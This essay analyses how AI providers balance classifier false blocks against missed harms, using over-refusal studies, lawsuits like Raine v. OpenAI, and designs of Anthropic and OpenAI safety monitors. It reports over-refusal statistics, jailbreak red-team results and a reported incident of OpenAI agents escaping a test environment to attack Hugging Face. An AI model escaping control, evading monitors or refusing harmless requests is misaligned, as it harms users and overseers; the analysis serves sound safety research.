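Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much people dislike refusals using 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. With controls for the models and for the length and relevance of the answers, an ethical refusal was still associated with a win rate about 37 percentage points lower.

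Voters were slightly more forgiving when the request looked harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% if it didn't. The tool did not flag about 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and these often concerned things like jokes or cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably false blocks, though the tool can also miss harmful prompts.

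Chatbot Arena voters pay nothing to vote and already have another answer on the screen. Someone who votes against a refusal there might still keep paying for a model that sometimes refuses, because it is better in other ways. Pasch therefore gives good evidence that refusals annoy people, but little evidence about how much revenue a provider loses as a result.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate 3,840 answers that a model had written in advance. They gave each participant an innocent or malicious motive for each question. The motive barely affected the ratings, which depended mainly on whether the answer matched what the participant expected. An answer with general information but no usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

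Participants preferred a full answer even when they had a malicious motive. A provider that adjusted its safeguards to raise satisfaction scores would therefore score higher for missing harmful requests as well as for reducing false blocks. The participants were role-playing, and real attackers are a tiny share of users, so the effect on an average score would be small, but the scores would not show that recall had fallen.

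### What error rates can and can't show

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a classifier that detects text about self-harm. They trained it on Reddit posts, and on other Reddit posts it had 98% precision and 96% recall. On 20,000 entries from internal logs of people using language models, precision fell to 30% and recall to 36%. The classifier caught 32 of the 89 entries about self-harm and wrongly flagged 74 others.

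Zhang and Ren write that false refusals leave classifiers of this kind "almost unusable" in practice. But the false positive rate was only 0.37% on the logs, compared with 1.8% on Reddit posts. Precision fell mainly because self-harm was much rarer in the logs. The researchers didn't measure how many users complained or left, so they can't say whether users would find the false alarms intolerable.

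The low recall was arguably a worse problem than the false alarms, but the team reduced both problems by adding false alarms from the logs to the training data. The classifier then caught 83 of the 89 entries and raised only 18 false alarms. The new training examples came from the same logs as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

Benchmarks of over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests, are even further from customer behaviour. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%. These models are now old, and the prompts were unusually hard because the researchers had a model write them to provoke refusals and kept only those that at least one model refused. In their comparison, a fixed group of models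 refused about 40% of the FalseReject prompts but only 6% of those in OR-Bench, an earlier benchmark.

A benchmark can still show which customers are likely to face false blocks. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Claims of legal authority made the models more likely to refuse. A prosecutor who explains why she needs an answer might therefore be refused more often than one who just asks. Customers with legitimate work in sensitive subjects probably meet far more false blocks than the average user, so an average false positive rate could hide a high risk of losing them.

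### How competition raises the cost

Customers annoyed by a false block can leave more easily if a rival is more permissive, or if they can run an open-weight model without the developer's classifiers. In the subscription example, if one false block in 100 led to a cancellation instead of one in 1,000, each block would cost the provider ten times as much on average.

Competition can also make the provider's loss larger than society's. When a customer moves to an equally good rival, the first provider loses the revenue, but the customer still gets the service and the rival gains a sale. Suppose a false block costs society $1, as in the earlier invented example, but costs the provider $10 because customers switch. If the provider bears 1% of the cost of missed harms, its best recall is 21%, down from 49% when a false block cost it $1. The second premise could therefore understate the problem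 in a very competitive market, though it would overstate the problem where users rarely leave, because those users would absorb most of the loss.

There is limited evidence that customers switch providers because of false blocks. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect users' choice of model. Proprietary models refused more often than open-weight ones but kept larger market shares because their answers were better. The open-weight models competed mainly for risky prompts. This suggests that a provider with a clearly better model can be strict without losing many customers, while providers whose models are easy to replace face more pressure to loosen their restrictions. However, the market shares come from a model of user choice based on votes, and the researchers did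 not track whether customers switched providers.

Complaints can show that users are annoyed without showing that they are leaving. For instance, users complained publicly about false blocks on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but some of them may have wanted to stay and have the product fixed.

### Grok and the limits of permissiveness

When Elon Musk's company xAI announced its chatbot Grok in November 2023, it advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress that person. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images made this way appeared on X.

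X at first put the responsibility on users. On 4 January 2026 it warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X and said it was also considering whether to investigate xAI.

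On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, by the law firm RPC, adds that X later restricted image creation and editing through that account to paying subscribers. *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the ban on editing covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal. X kept the permissive setting wherever the law did not make it costly, as the argument predicts for a provider that considers only its own costs.

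After the restrictions, the European Commission still opened an investigation on 26 January, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue if it finds that X broke the law, according to Crowell & Moring. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. Clubic also reported that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed more rules or should have enforced the ones it had.

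The case is evidence that a company will use permissiveness as a selling point and that regulators can make this expensive. It is weaker evidence about classifier thresholds, because the main fault was that Grok offered a harmful feature at all, which is a matter of product design and what the policy allows. The reports also don't show whether the feature won xAI any customers. The harm was unusually easy to see because the images were on a public website and the victims were identifiable. A missed request for help with a weapon, made in a private conversation, would probably not draw a regulatory response within two weeks.

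### Customers who pay for strictness

Some customers want more blocking. A bank may not want its chatbot to discuss self-harm or give investment advice, and an advertiser may not want its brand to appear beside sexualised images. For these customers, a block can be part of the service even if it annoys a user. Tsoy's economic model describes the same incentive, because in it a company can charge more for access to a safer language model.

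IBM has built a product for this market. *OneShield* (2025) describes a set of detectors for subjects such as health, finance, violence and self-harm, which businesses can combine to suit their own policies. The paper criticizes existing safeguards as hard to adapt to a particular company's needs. Zhang and Ren's self-harm classifier became part of IBM's system.

But the demand for strictness gives a provider only a limited reason to lower its own blocking thresholds. A business can add filters to a permissive model, but it usually can't remove the provider's classifiers from a strict one. A provider that wants to sell to both kinds of customer may therefore do best with lenient defaults and optional extra filters. Business customers also pay mainly to prevent answers that would embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits. A bank gains little when a classifier stops a stranger from getting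 help with a biological weapon through another company's product, so it has little reason to pay for a classifier that catches more of those requests.

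## What a missed harm costs the provider

According to the third premise, the provider bears a smaller share of the cost of a missed harm than of a false block. When a classifier lets a harmful request through, the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to tell anyone.

The people who suffer may never learn that an AI model played a part. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices. Their law firm, Edelson PC, argues in the *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI that without that search, the company's role "would have remained hidden forever".

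Even when a harm comes to light, its cause can be hard to prove. Someone who builds a weapon with a chatbot's help may also have used textbooks, online forums and a rival's model, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot made a difference. The damage may also come long after the conversation, when the team that chose the threshold has moved on.

Many victims are not customers, so they can't punish the provider by cancelling a subscription, but they can still sue. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports on a woman who sued OpenAI because her ex-boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. In April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the estate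 of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after consulting ChatGPT, is also suing. In both cases the victim's side knew who had used the chatbot, but someone harmed by an anonymous attacker usually wouldn't know that.

Each of these obstacles reduces the share of the harm that the provider pays for, and the reductions multiply. Suppose victims discover the provider's part in 20% of missed harms, a quarter of those discoveries lead to a successful claim, and the award covers half of the loss. The provider then pays 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 2.5% of the harm. In the invented example with normally distributed scores, a provider that bore this share and the full cost of false blocks would choose a recall of about 61%, while 93% would be best for society. Doubling the awards would raise recall only to about 69%. Legal fees and lost customers would increase the provider's share, perhaps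 by a lot.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay out more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for someone too poor to pay a court's award. A company that could cause more damage than it can pay for has a reason to count the damage only up to the value of its assets. It therefore takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. It also has less reason to buy full liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

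Suppose a missed request leads to an epidemic that costs $10 trillion, and the provider is worth $300 billion, which was OpenAI's valuation in 2025 according to the Raine complaint. Even if a court held the provider fully responsible, the provider could pay at most 3% of the loss. In practice it could pay less, because its value would probably collapse. A company of that size could easily pay a wrongful death claim of a few million dollars, but a start-up that offers an open-weight model to the public could owe everything it is worth after one serious incident.

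The law can cap payments well below a company's assets. Families affected by the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI in California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Their law firm said the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million (Darpan Magazine, 2026).

### Measuring recall in live use

A provider would have trouble finding and counting the harms its classifier misses. Suppose it handles 10 million conversations a day, its classifier catches 90 harmful ones, and 1 in 100,000 of the unflagged conversations is also harmful. The classifier misses about 100 a day, so its recall is about 47%. Without knowing this, the provider asks reviewers to read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random.

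A sample of 10,000 conversations should contain an average of 0.1 missed harms, so about nine times out of ten reviewers will find none. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 missed harms a day across 10 million daily conversations. The sample is therefore compatible with any recall from about 3% to 100%.

The provider would need to review a million conversations to expect to find ten harmful ones. At three minutes each and $30 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million. Finding ten would still leave recall uncertain, at about 33% to 65%. The reviewers would also make mistakes. If they labelled one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they would report about 1,000 false positives along with the ten real cases. A language model could review the sample more cheaply, but it might miss the same disguised requests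 as the classifier.

Sampling just below the threshold is more efficient because harmful conversations are more common there. In the invented example, the provider that bears 1% of the harm sets its threshold at about 3.04 and misses 51 harmful conversations a day. About 20 of them score between 2.5 and the threshold, as do about 50,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 conversations from this band would find about four harmful ones on average, compared with about 0.05 in a random sample of the same size from everything below the threshold.

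The other 31 score below 2.5, so a sample from the band can't contain any of them. These may be the most worrying cases, since a successful disguise gets a low score. The provider could add samples from every range of scores and weight each sample by the size of its range, but the lowest ranges contain nearly all of the traffic, which brings back the problem of random sampling.

Providers can also test a classifier by sending their own harmful requests through the live system. If it catches 450 of 500, recall on those requests is 90%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. That small margin is misleading if real attackers behave differently. Suppose 80% of real attacks resemble the test requests, and the rest use a method the testers haven't thought of. If the classifier catches only 10% of the attacks that use this method, its true recall is 74%.

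A similar gap appears in the Raine complaint, though the figures there are for GPT-4o's own answers, not for a classifier. The model had a perfect score on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges like those Adam Raine had.

Police, journalists or relatives discover some missed harms by tracing an event back to a conversation. These cases can expose weaknesses that no tester imagined, but they can't be used to calculate the classifier's recall, because nobody knows how many similar cases went undetected.

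In the earlier example, raising the threshold cut false blocks by 3,000 a day and let through 12 more harmful conversations. Those 12 would be almost impossible to find among ten million, so even a team that cared equally about both errors might think the change had done no harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation, although OpenAI could do so and did for requests such as copyrighted song lyrics.

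If that is right, the threshold wasn't the problem. A block set at 90% confidence would have triggered 23 times. If no block was attached to the scores, a lower threshold would only have flagged more messages.

The complaint also describes a failure to detect risk. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose, and it scored 0% for self-harm risk, too low for any usable threshold to catch. The complaint says that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, and his history contained dozens of earlier discussions of hanging. A classifier that used this history might have given the image a high score. OpenAI acknowledged cases in which "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of its August 2025 statement.

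A lower threshold helps only with harmful messages that score just below the old one. The provider needs a better classifier to catch messages that scored near zero, and it needs to respond better to messages that it flagged and then ignored.

The family blames commercial pressure. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation, because refusals reduced engagement. If this is true, OpenAI changed its policy line and the model's instructions for the reason the economic argument predicts. However, there are also clinical reasons not to cut off someone in distress.

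OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, it argued that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

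Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, citing the teenager's age, a ban on self-harm content and a clause limiting its liability. If courts accept such clauses, providers will bear even less of the cost of harm to their own users. The clauses may protect providers less against claims from bystanders who never agreed to them.

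The case has moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among several suits grouped as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated cases had apparently not reached trial by early December 2026, more than 19 months after Adam's death.

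The suit affected OpenAI long before any verdict. Claims Journal reports that after the family sued, the company announced changes to ChatGPT, including parental controls and alerts to parents. The threat of liability can therefore shift some of the cost of a missed harm back to the provider, even if no court orders it to pay.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers decided that it violated the usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's standard for telling the police.

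About a dozen employees had debated whether to act on the posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. So the classifier had worked, and experienced people had reviewed its result. The later criticism was about the decision on whether to refer the case to the police, a second threshold that people applied by judgment.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, writes that she kept using it through other accounts. It isn't clear whether those accounts contained anything a classifier should have flagged. If they did, detection may have failed as well as the ban, but recognising a banned user on a new account is a different task from scoring messages for harm.

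A lower classifier threshold could make this kind of failure more likely. It would send reviewers more accounts, and most of the extra ones would be harmless, so each case would get less attention unless the provider hired more staff.

OpenAI has since changed its referral standard. Within weeks of the shooting, a company official said OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits later, in April. Survivors filed 30 more in September, The New York Times (2026) reports. British Columbia's government also sued in California that month, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

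British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI will be difficult to win. The lawyer Kyla Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026), describes the province's legal theory as new and the obstacles as real. But unlike most victims of a missed harm, the plaintiffs can use OpenAI's own records to show that it noticed the account. If the classifier had missed the account, there might have been no evidence that the company knew anything.

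Under some legal theories, a provider that detects a danger and fails to act is more exposed to liability than one that never detected it. A provider worried about lawsuits might then prefer to flag less or keep fewer records. Courts could reduce this incentive by also holding providers responsible for dangers they should have detected.

### California's suit and other state cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform. The suit accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with rights a community shares. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

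An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

The case concerns agents in OpenAI's own tests, so it provides no direct evidence about the classifiers that screen users' requests. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators and had publicly disclosed only 27, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Missed harms are even harder for a regulator to find than these incidents, because the provider itself doesn't know about them.

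California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could matter much more than the penalties.

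Other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite incidents in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged violence, suicide or delusions.

Lawsuits over misleading claims don't always push a company to raise its classifier's recall, because it can reduce its legal risk by promising less instead. Disclosure laws limit that option.

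Courts may be willing to hold technology companies responsible for how they design their products. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a California case in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. In June 2026 the judge rejected the companies' attempt to overturn the verdict. The firm cautions that courts may treat language models differently and that appeals courts have not yet settled the main questions.

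A settlement can cost a provider a lot of money, but it leaves those questions open and doesn't establish what the law requires of other providers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the chatbot company Character.AI settled a closely watched case in January 2026 without admitting liability, ten months before the planned trial.

Governments can also act without suing, as the United States did with the export controls of June 2026 that affected Claude Fable 5.

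### Insurers, investors and reputation

Insurance can replace a rare future loss with an annual premium. If insurers charged less to providers whose classifiers had higher recall, a provider would save money as soon as it lowered its classifier's threshold. But insurers would have as much trouble measuring recall as providers do. They could ask for results on planted test cases instead, though providers might then tune their classifiers to the tests. If insurers refuse to cover AI misuse, the provider bears the cost up to the limit of its assets, and victims bear the rest.

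Investors care about legal risk when they can see it. SpaceX put a figure on Grok's legal risks in its filing, but only after the harm had become a public scandal. Investors have much less information when a classifier starts missing more than it used to without public notice.

Concern for reputation can make a provider stricter, but can also give it a reason to stay silent. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that survivors suing over Tumbler Ridge accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety. No court has tested that accusation yet. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that such incidents show the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

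The evidence supports the third premise best for harms that are hard to trace and for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. The evidence is weaker for harms like suicide, where families may find the chats and sue. OpenAI changed its product after Raine and its referral standard after Tumbler Ridge. It made both changes before any court had held it liable.

### When a visible case leads to too much blocking

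A single well-known case can cost a provider more than the harm cost, through lost customers, hostile regulators and dozens of lawsuits. When that happens, the provider bears more than the full cost of missed harms, so it will block too much even if it also bears the full cost of false blocks.

A provider is likely to apply the extra caution to the kind of harm that made the news. It might block far too much discussion of suicide and still miss requests for help with cyberattacks, because no comparable scandal has drawn attention to them. Neither mistake would be visible in an average recall figure.

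A false block can do serious harm in conversations about suicide. The Raine complaint treats OpenAI's old rule of outright refusal as safer, and perhaps it would have been for Adam. But a person who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a blunt refusal may not seek help elsewhere. People who write about a friend's death or their own recovery would get the same refusal.

Reports to the police carry a similar risk. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who would go on to attack someone. If it reported every banned user, it would report 1,999 other people for each future attacker. Police might visit some of them for writing a short story. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the conflict between public safety and protection from surveillance by companies and governments. In August 2025 OpenAI cited users' privacy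 as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

There is little evidence so far that these incidents have made providers block too much overall. OpenAI's known responses were fairly specific, and X restricted Grok's image editing only where the law required it. Overreaction would be hard to detect, though, because companies rarely publish how many harmless conversations they block or how many people they wrongly report.

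## How better classifiers and milder responses change the tradeoff

The argument's fourth premise is that the classifier's accuracy and the response to a flag stay the same. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have changed both. A more accurate classifier can catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, and a milder response makes each false positive less disruptive. Whether recall rises depends on how the provider uses these improvements.

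### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules on which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these samples. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the list of allowed content is essential for limiting false blocks. For instance, a rule that permits high-school chemistry leads the model to write harmless examples on the same subject as the dangerous ones.

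The prototype was very hard to get around. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single method of getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged in a February 2025 post that such a system "might be safer, but also might not be practical to deploy".

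The improved 2025 classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to rule out chance. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's researchers described this version as viable to deploy. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited nearly the same figures for refusals and computing costs, but wrote that these had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Perhaps the company's standards had risen, or perhaps researchers presenting a successor had a reason to stress the old system's faults. Either way, both teams treated a safeguard as ready for wide use only if it kept both low enough. This supports the first premise, at least insofar as a provider's own costs influence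 which safeguards it chooses.

The January 2026 system refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing and cuts refusals by 87%. The 87% is probably too high, because it compares two different kinds of measurement. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the new system's rate is about a third lower.

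| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk attacks found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The biggest gain was in computing. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, though the traffic may have differed between the measurements.

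### How the probe and the cascade work

The 2026 system checks an exchange in four steps:

1. As the main model writes, it computes activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harm.
2. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not raise an alarm.
3. If the average passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
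4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score a weight of 55% and the larger classifier's 45%. If the result passes a final threshold, the system blocks the answer.

Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin innocently. If the same opening led to harm half the time, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving it a score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then give the opening a low score and a higher one when the harm appeared.

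Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an example model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

In the trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. For 10 million exchanges, that would mean about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 blocks. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, users would have seen about 110 times as many blocks.

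The cost rule shows why the probe can be allowed so many false alarms. Suppose a second check costs a tenth of a cent and a false block costs $1. Only about 1 in 110 flagged exchanges ends in a block, so a false alarm from the probe costs about one cent on average. If a missed harm costs $100,000, as in the invented example, and the larger classifier catches nearly all of the harmful exchanges it checks, it is worth checking any exchange with more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of being harmful. The threshold for blocking an exchange outright was 1 in 100,000.

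The same kind of arithmetic explains the saving in compute. In the earlier cascade, the screening classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic brings the total down to about 5.5%. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

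A cascade can also lose recall, because the larger classifier only checks exchanges the probe flags. If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier catches 90% of those, overall recall is 88%. Combining their scores helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of about 7,000 attack exchanges, the pair did better than either alone, and better than two separate classifiers combined. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists would probably be affected most without a second check.

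### What the robustness tests measured

In Anthropic's later tests, people tried to find one attack that worked on eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks over 695,000 queries against the older design and one over 198,000 queries against the newest.

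If the newest system were no better than the older one, testers would have found three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the campaigns. It gave the later testers practice questions and the marking criteria, which should have made their task easier.

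These tests measure how much effort it takes to find a broadly useful attack, not recall on live traffic, where someone may need the answer to only one question. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest system, but experts outside the reward programme did find such methods for the earlier cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In a public demonstration of the 2025 version, nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

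A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. One attack on the prototype appeared to succeed because a fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI still uses the kind of cascade it described for GPT-5, with a topic filter followed by a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cascade covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and the reasoning model checks answers against a written list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

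Biology is easier to recognise than a biological threat, so even a fairly simple topic filter can have high recall. But it also sends many homework and ordinary laboratory questions to the more expensive reasoning model. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm itself, so it can pass on fewer harmless questions, but those signs are harder to detect than a topic.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the activations of the family's two more capable models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it. If the check finds nothing wrong, the text continues, so a false alarm causes the user only a short delay. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

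The extra layers did not make GPT-5.6 secure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found broadly effective attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to block the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

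Monitoring can still take a lot of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate monitor that checks whether an AI agent is exceeding its instructions, and says this monitor has a "significant compute cost".

### When a more accurate classifier has lower recall

A provider that chooses its classifier by overall accuracy can end up with lower recall. In *Reasoning's Razor*, the study by Apple researchers, reasoning cut recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a 1% false positive rate. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of harmful cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. According to the paper, recall fell because the researchers had to raise the threshold far above 0.5 to bring the false positive rate down to 1%.

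Reasoning had pushed most of the scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. The classifier initially gave one harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. The final score was close to that of a harmful message, so no threshold could separate the two.

In an invented example, a reasoning classifier and a direct one each score 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. The reasoning classifier gives almost identical scores, close to 1, to 80 harmful messages and 50 harmless ones, and low scores to the rest. It gets 94% of the messages right. The direct classifier scores 85 harmful messages and 150 harmless ones above 0.5, so it gets only 85% right. But it scores 40 harmful messages and only 10 harmless ones above 0.9.

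A 1% cap allows 10 false alarms. The direct classifier can catch 40 harmful messages with a threshold of 0.9. The reasoning classifier needs a threshold somewhere inside its cluster of near-identical scores. If the order within the cluster is random, a threshold that flags 10 of the 50 harmless messages also flags about 16 of the 80 harmful ones.

Averaging the scores from classifying with and without reasoning can improve recall, but the provider then has to pay for both. With the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 21.7% with reasoning, 33.5% without it and 34.3% with the average.

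In a cascade, the share of traffic that the second classifier can wrongly block depends on how much reaches it. If the first stage passes on 5.5% of all traffic and the provider will accept false blocks on 0.05% of all traffic, the second classifier can wrongly block about 0.9% of what it receives. Reasoning did badly at about that rate. If the first stage passed on only 1%, the second could wrongly block 5%, and the Apple researchers found that reasoning had a smaller disadvantage at that rate. But a more selective first stage would probably miss more harm. The study tested open-weight models on public datasets, so its results may not apply to OpenAI's specially trained monitor.

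### Responses milder than refusal

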